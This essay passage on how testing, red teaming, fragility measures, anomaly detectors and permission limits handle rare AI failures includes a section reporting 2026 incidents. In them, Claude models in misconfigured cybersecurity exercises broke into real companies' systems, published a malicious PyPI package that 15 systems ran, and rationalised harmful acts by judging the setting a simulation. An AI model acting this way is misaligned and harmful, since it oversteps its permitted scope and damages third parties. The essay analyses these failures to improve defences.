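Another answer is to use a test that the model's builders don't anticipate. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) does this with 19 adversarial attacks on image classifiers, 18 of them new. Each attack is a program that adjusts a distortion until the classifier makes a mistake. The snow attack, for instance, adjusts the brightness of individual flakes to mislead the classifier as much as possible, whereas ImageNet-C scatters its snow at random.

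The test consists of eight attacks that developers may not use in training. They can use the other 11 to tune their defences. The table gives the percentage of pictures that three classifiers identified correctly. The first two are versions of ResNet-50, one with standard training and one trained to resist small changes to pixels, which was the usual kind of defence. The third, DINOv2, is a larger model that learned from unlabelled pictures.

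| Attack | What it does to the picture | Standard ResNet-50 | Defended ResNet-50 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Alters its compressed form | 0.0 | 39.7 | 14.3 |
| Elastic | Warps it | 4.4 | 11.9 | 42.6 |
| Wood | Overlays rings like wood grain | 6.3 | 19.4 | 39.7 |
| Glitch | Shifts the colours in horizontal bars | 0.4 | 12.2 | 17.7 |
| Kaleidoscope | Overlays coloured polygons | 0.0 | 0.3 | 46.2 |
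| Pixel | Makes it blocky | 0.3 | 9.7 | 17.2 |
| Snow | Adds snowflakes | 0.1 | 15.4 | 14.2 |
| Gabor | Covers it with patterned noise | 0.9 | 2.5 | 29.9 |
| Average of the eight | | 1.6 | 13.9 | 27.7 |
| No attack | | 76.1 | 56.1 | 86.1 |

The defence helped against attacks it was not designed for, raising average accuracy from 1.6% to 13.9%. But the defended classifier still failed on 86% of attacked pictures, and it lost 20 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary ones. The benefit also varied widely between attacks, so anyone who had seen only the JPEG result would have badly overestimated how well the classifier could handle coloured polygons.

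DINOv2's higher score fits Kaufmann and colleagues' finding that general progress in computer vision had partly improved robustness to unforeseen attacks. They also found that specialised methods helped. On a set of smaller images, combining a defence against small changes with augmented training data raised accuracy under attack from 37.3% to 45.1%.

Too much training against a familiar attack can make a model worse at handling unfamiliar ones. In an earlier version of the paper, with the same title, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers against increasingly strong versions of one common attack. They used a different score, which compares a classifier's accuracy with that of classifiers trained specifically against the attack being tested. As they increased the strength of the training attack eightfold, the score against that attack rose from 72 to 88, but the average score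 against six other attacks fell from 42 to 32, a decline that testing only against the familiar attack would have missed.

The way testers choose withheld attacks affects how well those attacks represent real surprises. If the eight attacks were a random sample of all future attacks, a classifier's average score against them would estimate how well it will do against the next one. But Kaufmann and colleagues chose the eight for their variety and effectiveness, and nobody can randomly sample attacks that don't exist yet. All eight also leave the correct label unchanged, so they are surprises within known rules, unlike the casino's tiger, which fell outside the rules its managers had in mind.

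Kang and colleagues define an unforeseen attack as one unknown to the designer of the defence, and acknowledge that their attacks are not exhaustive. Their definition fits Taleb's view that a black swan depends on the observer, because the attack surprises the designer but not the tester. Once the attacks are published, other designers can train on them, and the test then measures preparation for a known hazard.

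### Searching without a list

Testers can also specify a way to search for failures instead of a list of events. In red teaming, people or other models try to make a system fail in any way they can. Automated search can start with a few prompts and keep rewriting them until the safeguards fail. Yu and colleagues recommend both, along with online portals where outsiders can report failures.

Sorting a model's behaviour without fixed labels can also reveal hazards. Yu and colleagues describe work by Ghosh and colleagues, who found that prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into distinct groups, such as planning an attack and writing a role-play. They also found that some harmless-looking prompts drew harmful responses and fell into the same groups as prompts already known to be unsafe. A single benchmark score for "violent wrongdoing" would have hidden both findings.

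A search can give a rough idea of how much it has missed. The statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing showed that the chance that the next find will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds found exactly once, divided by the total number of finds. If red teamers have recorded 2,000 failures, including 60 that are each the only one of their kind, about 3% of their next failures should be of new kinds. The team can therefore estimate how often it will find kinds of failure it has not thought of, but only if it keeps searching in the same way. The estimate also doesn't indicate how bad those failures will be.

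Searchers also have to recognise a failure when they see one, and a harmful action can look like normal work if nobody knows what it affects.

### Who had foreseen the 2026 test incidents?

Four incidents at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, are a good test of these replies because the company has published what it knew beforehand. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a computer and retrieve hidden information. According to the instructions, the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online.

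Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents disclosed. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, so it attacked a real company with the same name and got into a database with several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then identified the target as real and stopped. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from that January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems.

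Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the exercises, knew that the machines were online. But a leak in a test environment is a familiar kind of fault. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs would have helped reveal the leak sooner.

Anthropic had also already reported milder forms of the two problems it identifies in the models' behaviour: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions, and recklessness in pursuing a task. Claude Fable 5 had rationalised fixing prices in a business test after describing the practice as unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. Anthropic therefore does not consider the incidents a new kind of misalignment, although its tests before release had not shown that the behaviour could be this severe.

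Nobody had tested the combination. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the permitted targets. On this evidence, the incidents were at most black swans in a loose sense. They support the reply that somebody usually knows about the ingredients of a disaster, but they also show that this knowledge helps little if nobody considers the ingredients together.

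Mythos 5 had identified the danger early in its run, when it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the system's calendar showed the year 2026. This resembles the misperception in Lee and colleagues' theory, in which people treat a possible event as impossible. It is also an unusually literal case of the ludic fallacy, since the model treated the real internet as part of a game. But misperception is probably not the whole explanation. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the setting was real, its behaviour did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous.

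Once Anthropic knew what to test, the failure was easy to find. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. At that rate, three runs would have had a more than 99% chance of revealing the problem. That rate may be an overestimate, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, but even at 30%, ten runs would have had a 97% chance. So the earlier tests missed the problem because they lacked the right scenario, not because they had too few trials.

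A related test would not have reliably predicted how models behaved in the simulated cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic also gave models ordinary programming tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking out of a closed environment. Claude Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape, but it took severely harmful actions in 33% of the cybersecurity runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest escape rate, at 70%, but took severely harmful actions less often, in 27% of the cybersecurity runs.

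Anthropic's search of its old records became effective only after an accident at another company had made the hazard familiar. Nobody had noticed the January incident for months. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs, and it identified three incidents within another day. The review missed the set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

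Even after an event, people can disagree about what kind of event it was. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which would make better isolation the obvious remedy. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and had added tests for the behaviour itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case that supports the later view. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

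Adding more scenarios may not remove one limitation of the new tests. In the simulated exercise, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when their reasoning treated at least part of the setting as fake. Since the setting really was fake, Anthropic is cautious about how far the results predict behaviour on real systems. It also expects its tests to have other gaps.

PyPI's security systems removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had already run it. These defences screened for malicious packages regardless of who had written them, so PyPI did not need to foresee that an AI model would upload malware during a misconfigured exercise.

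## If rare events cannot be foreseen, what should be done besides testing?

A developer can reduce the harm from rare events by making a model fail less often or by limiting the damage each failure can do. Heavy tails strengthen the case for limiting damage, as the Pareto distribution shows.

Suppose the smallest loss counts as 1. Halving the number of failures halves the expected loss, whatever the tail exponent α. Now suppose that failures stay as frequent as before, but somebody makes sure that no single loss exceeds 100. The average loss falls from α/(α − 1) to

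1 + (1 − 100^(1−α))/(α − 1).

At α = 3, the limit makes almost no difference, lowering the average loss only from 1.5 to 1.49995. At α = 1.1, it lowers the average from 11 to 4.7, which is a bigger improvement than halving the number of failures. The limit also makes a wrong estimate of α less serious. Between α = 1.1 and α = 1.2, the average loss drops from 11 to 6 without the limit, but only from 4.7 to 4.0 with it.

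### Taleb's advice

Taleb writes that people can't change the distribution of extreme events, but they can change the payoff, meaning how those events affect them. A slightly wrong forecast can ruin an investor who has borrowed heavily, while an investor without debts can survive a much larger error. He therefore recommends keeping spare capacity, capping losses, and measuring fragility instead of trying to predict shocks.

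One of Taleb's ways to cap losses is a "barbell" portfolio, with most of the money in US Treasury bills and a little in very risky investments. Someone who puts 90% into the bills can lose little more than 10%, whatever happens to the rest. A company could do something similar by letting a new model act freely on a tenth of its work and using familiar methods for the remainder. This caps the damage only if a mistake in that tenth can't spread to everything else.

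Spare capacity costs money every year and looks wasteful until somebody needs it. Taleb notes that Goldman Sachs handled 24 times its average daily transaction volume on one day in August 2007, and asks whether 29 times would have broken the system. For a company that relies on an AI model, spare capacity might mean keeping enough trained staff to do the work if it has to switch the model off.

Taleb also thinks that risk figures can do harm. In testimony to the US Congress, he argued that numbers lead people to take more risk even when they know the numbers are unreliable. He cited an experiment by Mary Kate Stimmler in which people took more investment risk after seeing a complicated formula than after seeing a simple one with the same result. A benchmark score could have a similar effect on a company deciding how widely to use a model. Testers therefore have reason to be careful about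 how they present scores, but little reason to stop testing.

### How the fragility heuristic works

Fragility means that harm grows faster than the size of the shock. Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012), in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund, propose a simple way to check for it. Let f(x) be the harm at load x, and let Δ be a small change in the load. Then

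H = [f(x + Δ) + f(x − Δ)]/2 − f(x).

If harm rises linearly with the size of the shock, H is zero. If H is well above zero, the system is fragile, because a small increase in the shock adds more harm than an equal decrease removes.

Suppose a system causes harms of 10, 12 and 40 at loads of 90, 100 and 110. The harms at 90 and 110 average 25, compared with 12 at 100, so H is 13 and the system is fragile. A stress test at a load of 100 would find a harm of 12 but miss the jump to 40 at 110. Variation alone also increases harm. If the load alternates between 90 and 110, it still averages 100, but the harm averages 25 instead of 12.

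The paper's example from banking is Société Générale, which discovered a rogue trader's positions in January 2008 and sold about $70 billion of share-index futures in three days. The sale drove prices down. Ten sales of $7 billion each, spread over weeks or months, would have cost the bank far less.

The method's main advantage is that it can work with an inaccurate model. Taleb and colleagues compare it to measuring a child with a faulty tape measure, which gives the wrong height but still shows whether the child is growing. If a model of the system above underestimated every harm by half, it would give harms of 5, 6 and 20, and H would still be positive, at 6.5. But the method can fail if the model overestimates harm at some loads and underestimates it at others.

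They applied the heuristic to a stress test of 12 large US banks, using a scenario in which the economy barely grew from 2012 to 2016. The table shows the change in two banks' capital ratios, in percentage points. The milder and harsher cases shift credit growth, credit losses and income together.

| | Change in the main scenario | Further change in the harsher case | Recovery in the milder case | H |
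|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 3 | −8.5 | −19.5 | +6.2 | −6.6 |
| Bank 6 | −15.1 | −3.1 | +1.7 | −0.7 |

Less capital is worse, so a negative H indicates fragility here. The ordinary stress test ranked Bank 6 as the second most vulnerable of the 12 banks and Bank 3 as only the seventh. Yet Bank 3 was far more vulnerable than Bank 6 to a crisis slightly worse than the one in the test. H partly addresses Taleb's complaint that stress testers have to guess how severe a crisis will be, because it shows whether a wrong guess would matter much.

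### What counts as load for an AI system?

An AI system has no single equivalent of a fall in economic growth, but its load could be measured by requests per minute, the number of agents working together, or the number of steps an agent takes before a person checks its work. Another candidate is how closely systems depend on one another. In the simple cascade model, if each failure causes an average of 0.85, 0.90 or 0.95 further failures, the total is about 6.7, 10 or 20 failures, respectively. The average of the lowest and highest totals is 13.3, which is more than the middle total of 10, so the system is fragile to closer connections.

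For image classifiers, load could be the strength of a distortion. In Li, Hong and colleagues' experiment with noisy digits, ResNet-50's error rates at noise levels 4, 5 and 6 were 2.6%, 16.0% and 45.2%. The rates at levels 4 and 6 average 23.9%, so H is 7.9 percentage points and the classifier is fragile in this range. The best of the small networks had error rates of 22.2%, 52.3% and 73.5%. These give an H of about −4.5, which looks better than ResNet-50's even though the error rates are higher at every level. The small networks already failed so often at level 5 that their error rates had less room to rise. Testers therefore need to report the harm itself alongside H, and to start from a load that the system can still handle.

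Load is harder to define for language models. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (de la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez, 2026) tested five designs for systems of AI agents on 50 requests for assessments of a bank's risks and on 500 harder versions of them. The harder versions varied four kinds of difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1: contradictory evidence, too much material, ambiguous references and out-of-date information. An automatic judge scored the answers to the harder versions about a third lower for every design. A developer could use the same scales to compare the harm at, say, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.

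The heuristic's advantage over a list of scenarios is that nobody has to foresee what will increase the load. But somebody still has to choose what to measure. For example, considering larger amounts of everything the casino's managers tracked would not have revealed the risk of a tiger mauling the casino's performer.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An anomaly detector tries to recognise unfamiliar inputs so that the system can stop, ask a person or switch to a simpler method. Many detectors use the model's confidence in its answer, or measure how far the input's features (the numbers that represent it inside the model) are from those of the training data. Developers can add such a detector to a finished model without retraining it. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) points out that they also don't need any examples of the unfamiliar data.

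Detectors can do well on hazards that their designers had in mind. *Halt the Hallucination* (2026) tests a detector on pictures with simulated camera faults, such as dead pixels and stripes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the detector missed 3.3% of the pictures it should have flagged, compared with 40.1% for a standard method.

A detector's results on one kind of data are a poor guide to its results on another. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors on 17 image datasets, using each dataset in turn as the familiar data. Every detector accepted more than 80% of the unfamiliar images as familiar on at least one dataset. One method compares each image with a large set of outside words as well as the names of the familiar classes. With ImageNet as the familiar data, this lowered the share of accepted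 unfamiliar images by 13.1 percentage points, but with handwritten digits it raised the share by 38.4 points. A developer who chose this method for its ImageNet score could therefore end up accepting far more unfamiliar images on another kind of data.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why classifiers can fail to flag unfamiliar inputs. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns only the features that separate the two. If an aeroplane has some of the features that distinguish cats, the classifier may confidently call it a cat. Low confidence is also an unreliable sign that an image is unfamiliar, because some ordinary pictures of cats and dogs are ambiguous. In one test, they trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector that used the classifier's features to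 flag the dogs as unfamiliar scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that larger models and more data don't solve this problem, because the classifier still isn't trained to learn what makes unfamiliar things different. They may be right that no detector of this kind will be reliable everywhere, but some improvement is possible. De la Jara and colleagues combined each detector with two other signals and rejected an image if any of the three was unusual enough. For one detector, this reduced the average share of unfamiliar images accepted from 38.1% to 28.8%.

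False alarms limit how useful an anomaly detector is. A detector that accepts 95% of familiar inputs wrongly flags the other 5%. If one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, then among 10,000 inputs the detector raises about 500 false alarms and catches at most one real anomaly. That may be acceptable if the system responds to each alarm by asking the user a quick question, but not if it makes an emergency stop on a motorway.

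### Can a system learn from shocks?

A system could adapt when conditions change instead of stopping. Taleb calls something antifragile if it gains from shocks, and some researchers want machine learning systems to have this property.

Jin (2024), in *Preparing for Black Swans*, gives a formal definition for systems that keep learning while in use. At each step t, the system takes an action aₜ and suffers a loss ℓₜ(aₜ). Let uₜ be the action it is compared with, such as the best one under the conditions at the time. The system's dynamic regret is the extra loss from not always taking that action:

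R = Σ ℓₜ(aₜ) − Σ ℓₜ(uₜ).

Let V be the total change in the environment. Jin calls a system antifragile if its regret is R = h(V) for a strictly concave h, meaning that each further unit of change adds less regret than the one before. If h is the square root, for example, regret is 10 when V is 100 and 20 when V is 400.

This is weaker than the name suggests. A strictly concave function that never becomes negative, however large V grows, must keep rising. More change always means more regret, although each additional unit of change adds less regret than the one before.

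Even this weaker property is impossible in some environments. Suppose a fair coin decides each day which of two actions is right, and the wrong one incurs a loss of 1. Over 1,000 days, any learner makes about 500 mistakes, and the right action changes about 500 times. Over 2,000 days, both figures double. Regret grows in proportion to the amount of change because past days contain no information about the next one.

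Jin replies that real environments are seldom so unpredictable. Conditions may change smoothly, or switch between a few hidden states that a system can learn to recognise. Jin also suggests keeping a varied set of behaviours so that, for example, a damaged robot can try another way of moving. These approaches could make systems much better at handling ordinary change. But Jin acknowledges that assuming smooth or predictable change may exclude the surprises that made antifragility attractive.

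*Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) proves that a drone controller improves when it faces attacks of a strength it has not met before. The proof assumes that the strength changes slowly or stays constant for a while, so it doesn't cover a single sudden attack.

Jin and Lee use a looser definition in their 2025 position paper. They call a system antifragile if its average robustness gap, the difference between the best plan and the plan people mistakenly prefer, shrinks over time. To shrink it, they want developers to keep testing after release, invite outside testers, repeat old tests at set intervals and share the faults they find in a public catalogue. These are sensible practices, but a system could also meet the definition if its developers simply repaired faults faster than new ones appeared. Jin and Lee say that designing methods that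 reliably shrink the gap is an open problem.

The experimental evidence is modest. In *Antifragile perimeter control*, Sun, Makridis and colleagues (2024) simulated a city where traffic lights limit how many vehicles enter the centre. They gave their learning algorithm extra information about how quickly traffic was changing and rewarded it for keeping spare capacity. After 50 rounds of normal traffic, they made disruptions steadily worse for another 25. In the final round, total travel time was 27.6% lower than with an ordinary learning algorithm when demand had grown, and 41.9% lower when the roads had lost capacity.

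Travel times still got worse as disruption increased. Sun and colleagues measured fragility by skewness, which is positive when the worst results lie further from the average than the best ones. In the test with growing demand, skewness was 0.43 for their algorithm and 0.84 for the ordinary one, so theirs was less fragile but not antifragile. They say it is unsuitable for catastrophes in which the network quickly reaches gridlock.

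A system also has to survive a shock to learn from it. Suppose the first shock has a 10% chance of destroying a system, and each shock it survives halves the chance that the next one will destroy it. Its chance of surviving every shock is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81%. The first shock, which comes before the system has learned anything, accounts for more than half of the 19% risk of destruction.

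Jin argues that developers should allow only recoverable failures, in simulations or small trials, as do Jin and Lee. This works well for hazards that also occur in small forms, but less well when the large event differs in kind from the small one, as gridlock differs from a traffic jam. Developers can also avoid some of the danger by learning from other people's accidents, as Anthropic did from OpenAI's, but only if the rest of the world survives the first accident.

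### Limiting permissions, scale and speed of release

Limiting what a model can do reduces the damage from a failure even if nobody foresaw it. If a customer-service agent can refund at most $100 without approval, a single bad decision costs at most $100, whether the cause is a strange request, a malicious customer or a software bug. But the operator also needs a limit on total refunds. If 10,000 copies of the agent each make the same mistake once, the operator can lose $1 million, and the copies could repeat the mistake a minute later.

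Limits on a model's actions have to work even when the model misunderstands its situation. In Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity exercises, the models were told they were offline when they were not. Blocking the network connection would have prevented their attacks no matter how they interpreted the evidence, provided somebody had checked that the block worked.

Staged release limits how many people an undiscovered fault can harm. If a flaw harms one user in 1,000 and the developer notices it during a first stage with 10,000 people, it harms about ten people instead of the many thousands it might affect in a full release. When deciding whether to expand, the developer could apply Taleb's principle that people in risky situations need evidence of safety rather than evidence of danger. The developer would then need a positive reason to move to the next stage, and an absence of complaints might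 not be enough.

A small first stage can also reveal problems that simulations underestimate. OpenAI's simulation greatly underestimated the rate of "calculator hacking". At the real rate, 10,000 replies would have had a 97% chance of including at least one case, although someone would still have had to recognise it.

Releasing a system in stages does little to reveal very rare faults. If a flaw harms one user in 10 million, a trial with 10,000 users has only a 0.1% chance of revealing it. A small trial also can't reveal a failure that depends on scale. A trading program might work well for one firm but cause a market crash when 50 firms use it, because the programs then react to one another's trades. Permanent limits on use protect against such failures better than a slow start followed by unlimited growth.

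### How much do layers of defence help?

Developers can combine these measures so that a failure has to get past several of them to cause harm. Suppose three measures each stop 90% of failures, and their weaknesses are independent. Then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, of the failures would get past all three.

Now suppose that 2% of failures defeat all three layers together, perhaps because the layers rely on the same faulty sensor. The other 98% face independent layers as before. The share that gets through is

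0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.021,

or about 1 in 50. That is 21 times as many as the independent calculation predicts, even though only a small minority of failures share a cause.

Adding a fourth layer that misses the same failures would hardly help, since the total would still be just over 2%. A fourth layer that stopped half of the shared failures would reduce the total to about 1%, even if it stopped no more ordinary failures than the other layers do. Developers therefore gain more from adding a different kind of defence than from adding another of the same kind. A language model that checks another model's work may misread the same evidence, while a spending limit or a blocked connection doesn't depend on reading the evidence.

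Experiments by de la Chica and colleagues give some reason for caution about relying on extra copies. In one design, three AI analysts worked separately before another step combined their answers. This design scored highest of the five on ordinary requests (0.840) but lowest on harder ones (0.543), where a single agent scored 0.566. The differences are small, but there was no sign that the additional analysts protected the system against difficult material.

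Ordinary tests may not reveal a weakness that the layers share. If 2% of failures defeat every layer and testers try 50 failures, there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 will defeat every layer. Testers can look for shared causes directly by cutting off a sensor or giving every layer the same false information, then checking which layers still work.

### Why robustness still matters

Detectors and fallback systems need to be robust too. Many of them are machine learning models, and they are used in the conditions where such models are least reliable. De la Jara and colleagues found that a detector that did well on one set of images could fail badly on another. If heavy snow makes a car's camera unreliable, an anomaly detector that uses the same camera may also fail, and the backup driving system may never have been trained to drive in snow.

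Even a system that detects every unusual input needs a safe fallback. A model that sorts photographs can leave a strange one for a person to label later, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air while its software waits for advice, so some part of the system has to cope with the unusual situation. Jin similarly treats robustness as the safety net that makes careful experimentation possible.

Robustness and limits also work well together. In the formula risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability, halving either exposure or vulnerability halves the risk, and halving both cuts it by three-quarters. When further limits become harder to add, making the model more reliable may be an easier way to reduce the remaining risk.

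Limits on a model can do harm when they prevent it from doing useful work. Suppose a medical model correctly diagnoses 90 out of 100 patients with rare diseases, and the local doctors would get 70 right without it. Restricting the model to common diseases would prevent its 10 errors, but the doctors would make 30. The restriction might still make sense if the model's errors were much more dangerous than the doctors', or if thousands of hospitals would make the same errors at once. Otherwise, patients would be better off with a model that handles rare cases well and a doctor who can overrule it.
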